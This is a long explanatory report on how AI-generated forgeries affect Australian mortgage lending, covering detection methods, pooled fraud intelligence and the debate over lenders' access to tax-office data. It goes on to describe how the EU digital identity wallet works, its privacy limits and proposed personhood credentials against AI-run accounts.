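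AI matters most for borrowers who act alone, because few of them had the skills once needed to alter a document. They also have a strong motive. According to The Nightly's *Australian banks seek direct access to ATO data* (2026), the major banks are now reluctant to lend more than five times a person's salary before tax. At that multiple, someone who earns A$100,000 can borrow A$500,000, or A$650,000 if he changes his payslip to show A$130,000.

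Luci Ellis, Westpac's chief economist, told senators in July that the banks wanted new checks to head off a problem that "could become much bigger," not because of the system as it stood. Her testimony tempers other bankers' warnings at the same hearing. Walsh (2026), in *Why Commonwealth Bank's $1 billion suspected loan fraud*, argues that AI can fake documents so well that every bank must rethink its security. That would be sound advice even if most of the suspect loans turned out to involve older methods.

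### The survey of 1,018 borrowers

In October the research platform OurTop10 published an online survey in which 18 per cent of 1,018 borrowers said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application. Ten per cent named bank statements, 9 per cent employment documents, and 6 per cent payslips or other proof of income. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) notes that the survey did not separate honest uses from false ones, although the article's headline treats all of these borrowers as forgers.

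A borrower can use AI to create a loan document without lying, for example by asking a chatbot to tidy a letter from an employer or put a year of freelance income into a table. Christa Malkin of AFG, a company that connects brokers with lenders, made the same point to Martin (2026) in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*. It is harder to think of an innocent reason to create a bank statement, though some respondents may have meant a summary of their spending.

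Although the 18 per cent figure may greatly overstate fraud, it could understate how common AI use is among recent applicants. The survey found the practice among 56 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 and 36 per cent of those aged 30 to 45, so at least half of the sample must have been over 45 for the overall figure to be only 18 per cent. Some of those older people may have taken out their loans before these tools existed.

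### Reading the papers more closely

Lenders and brokers still begin by inspecting the documents an applicant sends. Malkin says that altered documents usually look right overall but contain errors in the details. A running balance may not add up, the spacing may shift down the page, or a transaction description may not match the bank's usual format. File metadata, the hidden record of how and when a file was made, can also reveal a forgery.

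These clues are mistakes made during forgery, and better tools make fewer of them. The experienced loan reviewers whom Ren and colleagues tested rarely found real traces of forgery, and AI detectors are unreliable on files from outside the laboratory. Fortiro, which sells document checks, says 7 per cent of the documents it sees show signs of fraud, according to Australian Broker's *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*. The share of all loan papers that are forged may be lower, because lenders may send Fortiro the doubtful ones and the company benefits from a high number.

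Comparing documents with one another works better, because a forger has to keep the whole set consistent. The salary on a payslip should match the deposits on the bank statement. AUSTRAC also advises lenders to compare a customer's payslips with the usual finances of people in that occupation. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group, which works with brokers, described people who pay for payroll software to generate proper-looking payslips. Brokers catch them by checking the payslips against bank statements and records the applicant can show from the tax office's website.

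The comparison fails when someone pays money into the applicant's account at regular intervals so that it looks like wages, which brokers call salary staging. Every line on the statement is accurate, so only questions about the job will uncover the deception.

### Each bank sees a fragment

"Each bank may see only one fragment," Thomas said. If a dishonest broker places three loans with invented employers at each of ten banks, each bank has three odd files among thousands and no particular reason to connect them. If the banks pool their records, they can see that all thirty files list the same broker, and perhaps the same accountant.

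Operation Claw pooled data through the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which AUSTRAC, banks, police and other agencies share intelligence. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly in loan applications. AUSTRAC circulated its first list of warning signs to more than 100 lenders and industry bodies so they could check their own loans against it, and about 1,800 reports of suspicious activity followed. According to The Adviser's *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*, the agency passed the names of about 200 brokers, lawyers, accountants and companies to the police, tax agencies and the corporate regulator.

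Pooling works against organised groups because they reuse people and companies. It does little about a nurse who alters one payslip for one loan, because there is no second application to connect with hers. It also tends to work late, because a pattern appears only after several applications have gone in. Thomas said the best time to stop a fraud is before the bank approves the loan. The credit bureau Equifax runs a shared exchange of suspicious applications, which lets lenders see some of these warnings sooner.

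Lenders and the government are also working on a register of brokers involved in questionable deals, according to The Nightly's *Mortgage fraud*. The *Australian Financial Review* had found that some bank employees lost their jobs and returned as brokers. A register would prevent this, but a broker listed on suspicion alone could lose their livelihood. AUSTRAC says it passed on the names as intelligence, which is well short of proof.

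The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also contributes to pooled data. *Notice of an AFCX data-matching program* (ATO, 2025) covers a programme with the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which banks share information about fraud. The programme's aims include detecting false tax refunds, identity takeover and organised crime. It was not set up to check an individual applicant's salary.

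### How far to blame the brokers

Brokers arranged 81.6 per cent of new home loans in the June quarter of 2026. In February a Commonwealth Bank spokesperson said that people were attempting fraud "through mortgage broking and referral channels." The bank used to pay commissions to estate agents and other partners who sent it customers, but it now accepts referrals only from clients who have held a loan with it for at least six months.

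In November ANZ's chief executive, Nuno Matos, told a parliamentary hearing that most of the fraud found by his bank's review came through brokers. Westpac's chief executive was also wary of brokers who help customers lie. Matt Comyn of the Commonwealth Bank declined to single out brokers. Ell (2026), in *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*, quotes the brokers' reply that banks should compare rates of fraud, not raw numbers.

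The brokers are right about the arithmetic. If brokers arranged 81.6 per cent of a bank's loans but only 70 per cent of its suspect ones, the other 18.4 per cent of loans would contain 30 per cent of the suspect ones. A broker's loan would then be about half as likely to be suspect as one the bank arranged itself. ANZ's share of loans from brokers may differ from the national figure, and Matos's "most" could mean 51 per cent or 95. Until banks publish the rate of suspect loans for each channel, his statement shows little about whether brokers are riskier.

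Brokers have a duty to verify a client's finances. Buchanan warned that brokers who simply accept a payslip at the office can no longer expect that to protect them from accusations of complicity. Malkin told brokers not to assume that the lender's software will catch everything, and advised them to ask the client about a suspicious document first, since there may be an innocent explanation. If doubts remain, both say the broker should hold the application back, record the concerns and take them to a compliance team. Making brokers responsible gives them a reason to look harder, but they see the same PDFs as the bank, and a broker who is involved in the fraud will not report it.

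### Asking the source

A lender can avoid judging whether a document is genuine by getting the information directly from the organisation that issued it. With the borrower's permission, a service can collect statements from the borrower's bank or confirm a job with the employer. The borrower never handles the data, so he cannot change it.

Employers can check expense claims in much the same way. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has become the most common way to fake a receipt, ahead of website templates. Figures on these fakes come from expense software vendors, who see only their own customers' claims and sell fraud checks. A company that issues payment cards can match each receipt to the merchant, date and amount on the card record. A made-up restaurant bill will have no matching payment. This method misses cash purchases, and it can't show whether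 a real A$90 payment was for a client's lunch or a birthday dinner.

Australia's Consumer Data Right is a legal framework that lets customers instruct a bank or energy company to send their data to an accredited recipient, which may be another bank. The data includes balances, transactions and existing debts. In March 2025, 101 companies supplied data through the scheme and there were 39 accredited recipients, according to Treasury (2025), the federal finance ministry. The scheme has since expanded to non-bank lenders.

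*ATO data sharing in CDR is key to fighting fraud, majors say* (Barnes, 2026) reports that only about 1.3 million of some 28 million Australians use the Consumer Data Right (CDR), and that Westpac executive Damian MacRae called take-up "extremely low" despite years of investment. Bank data also leaves out much of what a lender needs to assess income, and borrowers can stage salary deposits to mislead lenders. Lenders therefore still ask for payslips, tax returns and notices of assessment, which are the tax office's statements of what a person earned and owes.

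### Why tax records are missing

The tax office already holds much of this information, but the secrecy provisions of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 stop it from giving a person's records to a bank, even when the person asks. In July, the Australian Banking Association, the banks' lobby group, told senators that real income data was the best defence against fake income documents (*ABA opening statement to Senate Select Committee on Productivity in Australia*, 2026). The association wants customers to be able to send their tax data through the Consumer Data Right when they apply for credit.

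The four largest banks, the customer-owned banks and the brokers' associations support sharing tax office data with lenders. Tchetchenian (2026), in *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR*, reports that the Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia asked for only the information lenders need, not entire tax records, and for brokers to be able to see it from their first interview with a client.

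Banks wanted access to applicants' tax data before chatbots could produce fake payslips. According to iTnews' *CBA backs bank push for access to tax data*, Macquarie proposed one-off sharing of tax data with the customer's consent, and the Commonwealth Bank supported the idea in evidence to a Senate inquiry around 2020. The banks hoped to catch applicants who overstated their income, and they also stood to save time. MacRae described their current problem as "a verification issue," because checking documents slows down loans they would otherwise approve quickly. AI has strengthened the banks' case for sharing tax data, which would cut their costs even without the threat of AI forgery.

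In May 2026 the federal budget set aside A$62 million over two years for the Consumer Data Right. The budget papers committed the government only "to explore the potential" for including tax data, according to The Adviser's *Budget backs ATO data sharing in CDR push*, though some reports took this as a promise to include it. In July the tax office told senators that it was examining the idea with Treasury and that no one had made a decision. The Senate committee backed the idea in August and noted that Norway, Finland, Estonia, Singapore and the United States already share tax data for loan applications, according to Barnes (2026) in *Senate inquiry backs ATO data sharing in CDR*. On November 9 the idea was still a proposal before Treasury.

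The government did announce a change in May that is easy to confuse with this one. It plans to let the tax office share protected information with approved private-sector programmes that prevent fraud. But Treasury limits this to fraud connected with the tax and superannuation (pension) systems, so a false payslip sent to a bank may not qualify. During the consultation, the Institute of Public Accountants (2025) objected that Parliament, rather than a minister, should specify each exception to tax secrecy.

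### What a tax record would catch

Tax data would expose an employee who changed the salary on a PDF payslip, as long as the employer reported the true figure. It would also make salary staging more expensive. A person who earns A$100,000 but claims A$130,000 would need an employer willing to report the extra A$30,000, which would add A$9,000 a year in tax at a rate of 30 per cent. Those obstacles would deter most people tempted to alter a payslip, but a syndicate with its own shell company might pay the tax to borrow another A$150,000.

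A tax record also doesn't show who paid the deposit on a house or who is making the repayments, and Operation Claw found problems with both. Malkin supports adding tax data, particularly for self-employed borrowers, but cautioned in Martin's article that genuine figures can still be incomplete.

### Consent that is not free

Angel Zhong, a professor of finance at RMIT University in Melbourne, raised three objections in Information Age. If a bank will not lend without tax data, the borrower's consent is not really voluntary. Banks might also use the data for marketing or to set prices. And any new channel for sensitive government data gives hackers another target.

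She proposed that lenders should "verify, don't share." The borrower would declare an income, such as A$130,000, and the lender would ask the tax office whether it broadly matched the records. The tax office would answer yes or no, and the lender would never see the tax return. The lender would therefore hold little data that it could misuse or a thief could steal.

If the tax office accepted any stated income within 10 per cent of its own record, a person who earned A$100,000 could claim A$110,000 and borrow A$50,000 more. A lender could also work out an applicant's exact income by trying one figure after another, so the tax office would have to limit the number of queries. Some honest applicants would get a "no", for example because they had received a pay rise since their last tax return, and would need a way to explain the difference.

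Zhong's scheme protects privacy better than sending the whole record, but it does not answer her first objection. If borrowers can refuse the check and send a PDF instead, those with forged payslips will refuse. A bank that knows this will suspect everyone who refuses, including people who only want to keep their tax affairs private, and will probably ask them for more proof or turn them down. Honest borrowers will therefore find it harder to refuse as the check becomes more useful against forgers.

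## The European digital identity wallet

The European digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds facts an authority has digitally signed. A lender that receives one of these facts can check the signature without telling the authority whose information it is checking. If the lender instead asks the tax office to confirm an income, it doesn't have to rely on the borrower's PDF, but the tax office learns that the person wants a loan.

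### What member states must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer its citizens, residents and businesses at least one wallet. Individuals get it free, and nobody has to use it. The wallet must let users identify themselves online and in person, sign documents, and choose which facts to reveal (selective disclosure).

The deadline for EU member states to offer a digital identity wallet is December 24, 2026. That is 24 months after the first technical rules took effect, including the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024). They did so on December 24, 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

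The duty to accept wallets falls on three groups:

| Who must accept a wallet | From when |
|---|---|
| Public bodies whose online services require electronic identification | End of 2026 |
| Medium and large companies that must, by law or contract, check users with two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone. Banks, telecoms, energy and health are examples | End of 2027, if the user asks |
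| Very large online platforms that require users to log in | The regulation sets no separate date. They must accept it if the user asks, and may request only the minimum data |

### Which countries have one

Latvian official Gatis Ozols said on December 2, 2026, that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The Commission was still working on the rules for certifying wallets.

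Denmark, France and Italy have apps that people can already install. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered and 24 that would be late. iGrant.io's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, also listed three live systems on October 26, all still waiting for EU recognition. Liang (2026), in *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, reported a Romanian launch in September, which the tracker did not count as live. In July, RIA expected three unnamed countries to have certified wallets by the end of the year, but that looks optimistic after Ozols's statement.

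Denmark's app, AltID, had more than 230,000 downloads by July 23, according to B.T.'s *230.000 har hentet ny mobilapp til digital legitimation* (2026), but it held only a proof of age and an identity card.

Germany's wallet, d-you, will be nine days late. It opens on January 2, 2027 with about 40 partners from business, research and government, according to the digital ministry's press release *d-you* (BMDS, 2026). Estonia, where people have long used electronic identity cards, only opened the tender for its wallet in May 2026 and expects to need about a year to sign a contract.

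Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a report on a joint test in which fewer than a quarter of member states took part with wallet-enabled applications. According to the report, wallets are also only useful if there are credentials to put in them and services that accept them.

### One fact, from the register to the bank

Suppose Marta has moved house and her bank needs her new address. Today she might send a photograph of an electricity bill, which anyone can fake for a few cents.

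To use a wallet instead, Marta first sets up the app. In the European Commission's demonstration video, the user chooses a PIN and connects the app to the national identity system. Like a signing camera, Marta's phone generates a private and a public key, and it keeps the private key in protected hardware.

The population register then issues her credential. For each fact about her, it picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that protects a signed photograph:

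hash = H(salt, "address", Marta's address).

It puts these hashes in a list and signs the list together with the phone's public key:

signature = Sign(register's private key, list of hashes + phone's public key).

The phone stores the facts, the salts, the list and the signature. The salts prevent recipients from guessing facts that Marta withholds. There are only about 40,000 possible dates of birth in the past 110 years, so without salts a bank could hash them all and check which result was on her list.

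The bank must first register in its own country and declare what data it will request. When Marta logs in to report her move, the bank's website sends her wallet a request for her address, along with a new random number. The wallet shows her who is asking and for what. If she approves, it sends the address with its salt, the list of hashes and the register's signature. It also signs the bank's random number with the phone's private key. Her date of birth and identity number stay on the phone.

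The bank's software then carries out four checks:

1. It hashes the address with its salt and looks for the result on the list.
2. It verifies the register's signature and confirms that the register is an approved issuer.
3. It verifies the phone's signature on the random number, using the public key that the register signed. This shows that the credential came from the phone to which the register issued it.
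4. It checks that nobody has revoked the credential. The authority can publish a long list with one binary digit for each credential. Because the bank downloads the whole list, the authority does not learn whose entry the bank wanted.

### What a forger can still do

A perfect AI-generated image of Marta's identity card would not help an impostor, because none of these checks involves a picture. The impostor would need the register's private key to sign a false address, or the key inside Marta's phone to use her real credential. Replaying a recording of one of her earlier exchanges would not work either, since the bank sends a different random number each time. BAGFW, an association of German welfare organisations, also explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that a recipient can check a credential automatically, but not a photograph of an identity card.

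This protects the bank only if it insists on the wallet. Under the regulation, people must still be able to use other means of identification, so an impostor can claim to have no wallet and send the picture instead. If income checks with the Australian tax office were voluntary, forgers could avoid them in the same way.

Someone who steals Marta's phone needs her PIN or fingerprint to use the wallet, and she can have it revoked. A thief who has watched her type the PIN can use the wallet until she reports the theft.

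It may be easier to deceive her. A fake online shop could apply for a loan in her name, receive the bank's request for her identity and pass it on to her as an "age check." Her wallet would correctly name the bank, but that would be her only warning. A fraudster could also trick her into connecting her national identity to an app on his own phone. This is harder in Germany because users need the PIN of their electronic identity card to set up the wallet, as Heeger and Steiner (2026) explain in *Das Soll-alles-können-Projekt*. They expect the requirement to slow down honest users too.

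People can also commit fraud together. The bank knows that Marta has logged in, but if it asks only for an address, it cannot tell whether the address came from her wallet or a friend's. Asking for her name as well would solve this but would reveal a second fact.

Signatures do not help if the register is wrong. Someone who registers under a false name, by using a forged birth certificate or bribing an official, receives a genuine credential that passes all four checks. The regulation requires states to verify identity to the highest of its three levels of assurance, so the quality of that initial check matters more than before.

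A flaw in the wallet software would affect everyone who uses it. The state must then suspend the wallet without delay, and withdraw it if it cannot fix the problem within three months. Honest users would lose access along with the attackers, as Nikon's photographers did when the company revoked its certificates.

### Can anyone follow the holder?

Salted hashes hide the facts that Marta withholds, but each recipient still sees the register's signature and her phone's public key. If she proves her age to a wine shop and a dating site with the same credential, both receive the same signature and can compare records to discover that they share a customer.

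Under the regulation, the technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data that allows them to track or link a person's transactions, unless the person explicitly agrees. The framework must also support techniques that prevent linking where a service does not need to know who someone is. The original text required "unlikeability," which a correction of April 2025 changed to "unlinkability" (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026, *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*).

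The designers' main remedy is to issue credentials in batches. Marta's phone might receive 30 copies, each with a different key and signature, and use each copy once. The wine shop and the dating site would then have no key or signature in common. But the register made all 30 copies and could recognise any of them. If the dating site passed its copy to the register, or a hacker stole the records of both, Marta's visit could be traced to her. In a separate talk, the cryptographer Lehmann calls batches expensive and cumbersome and concludes that the current solution does not meet the regulation's own requirement. Moro (2026) also finds that the wallet's default formats fall short of true cryptographic unlinkability.

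Cryptographers prefer anonymous credentials, which they have studied for about 25 years. The phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid signature for someone over 18, without showing the signature itself. It makes a new proof each time, so not even the issuer can link two proofs. According to the regulation's preamble, states "should" use such methods, but preambles are not binding.

One practical obstacle is that the protected chips in phones handle only a few standard kinds of signature. BBS#, a scheme described in an abstract from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), was designed to overcome such limits. According to the abstract, it was tested on several smartphones, and a transaction took about 70 milliseconds on one type of Android security chip. That is fast enough for a shop counter, but tests on a few phones don't show that the scheme would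 work in a certified national system.

Governments mostly answer the fear of tracking by describing how their apps store data. Kott's *Den blev kaldt ”GokkePas” og ”Appdolf Hitler”* (2026) reports that when Denmark asked the public to name its app, the more than 3,000 suggestions included "Mit1984" and "Stasiapp." Adam Lebech of the country's digital agency told Kott that the app logs nothing, has no central infrastructure and keeps all data on the phone. This is a good answer to the fear of a government database, but not to the cryptographers' concern, because the matching they describe would use records kept by shops and issuers. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital rights groups were still warning in September that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

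None of this matters much for Marta's change of address, because her bank already knows who she is, but it does matter for people who visit a site they don't want the state to know about.

### More requests, and no way around the phone

epicenter.works' *eIDAS ARF 1.0*, a critique by an Austrian digital rights group, argues that the wallet gives services a reason to identify people who are now anonymous. The checker's sum in the first section supports this, because a wallet reduces the cost of a check to almost nothing. The loss of privacy falls on the customer, so it does not enter the company's sum at all.

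The regulation bars services from requesting data they did not declare when they registered, and from refusing a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user. But according to the preamble, registration should not involve approval in advance, so a company can declare an excessive request and start making it. Enforcement then depends on complaints, which users can send to the data protection authority from the app.

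Under the regulation, access to services and jobs must not be "in any way" restricted or made disadvantageous for people who do not use a wallet, including those without a suitable phone. The regulation does not fund the staff and counters they would need, and a bank with few such customers has little reason to keep the alternative to the wallet quick. Courts may have to decide whether a week's wait for a check of paper documents counts as a disadvantage.

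The wallet also makes its holders depend on the state that identifies them and on the companies that make their phones. The regulation requires that a wallet can be revoked at the user's request, after a security breach or on the user's death. Authorities control the credentials inside it, so an authority that withdraws a driving licence can withdraw the digital version too. The app's source code must be open, so outsiders can check what it does. Germany plans to let private companies certify their own wallets later, according to BMDS's *Frequently asked questions*, though users would still need the state's identity data to fill them.

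Phone makers control the protected chips and short-range radio that a wallet needs, and the regulation's preamble says they should not refuse access. Until enough phones have certified chips, a wallet can keep its keys on certified hardware elsewhere, which reduces its dependence on the phone maker but adds another operator that users must trust.

### Proving that someone is a person

A forum that wants to keep out thousands of AI-run accounts needs to know that each account belongs to a different human, but it doesn't need anyone's address or age. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposed a tool for this. The group included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft.

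An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. When the person joins a service, the phone would compute

pseudonym = F(secret in the credential, name of the service).

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. At another forum the same person has an unrelated pseudonym, and nobody can connect the two or trace either to a name, even if the forums and the issuer cooperate. An organisation with 20 employees and 10,000 AI-run accounts could keep 20 of those accounts, or 100 if the forum accepted credentials from five issuers.

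The proposal relies on Adler and colleagues' view that AI could not appear in person at an office or break modern cryptography. It marks real people, whereas Dennett's plan would mark machine-made ones, so it does not need AI developers to cooperate. But a credential does not show that a human wrote a particular message, because its owner can let a program use the account. Owners can also rent out their credentials. At a hypothetical price of €20 each, 10,000 accounts would cost €200,000, which would stop most spammers but not a wealthy government.

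Adler and colleagues also worried about people who could not get a credential and about the power that issuers would gain. The largest attempt so far, World, has raised similar concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it, and it was already operating when the paper came out. Its Orb device scans a person's iris to check that they have not enrolled before, and the person receives an identifier they can use without giving a name. World expanded to the United States in the spring of 2025. By then, Brazil's data protection authority had barred it from paying people for scans, saying that payment could distort their consent. Indonesia suspended the service that May.

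Europe has tried a narrower version. AltID's proof of age lets a Dane show a website that she is old enough, and Lebech says it was the first app the Commission listed as meeting the EU's standard for age checks. It does not stop her from opening ten accounts. The pseudonyms that the wallet must offer don't prevent this either, because users choose them and can create as many as they like. A state could enforce one credential per person, since its register should already list each resident once. However, it would need the anonymous credentials that the wallet's default design leaves out to keep the register from revealing who is behind each pseudonym.
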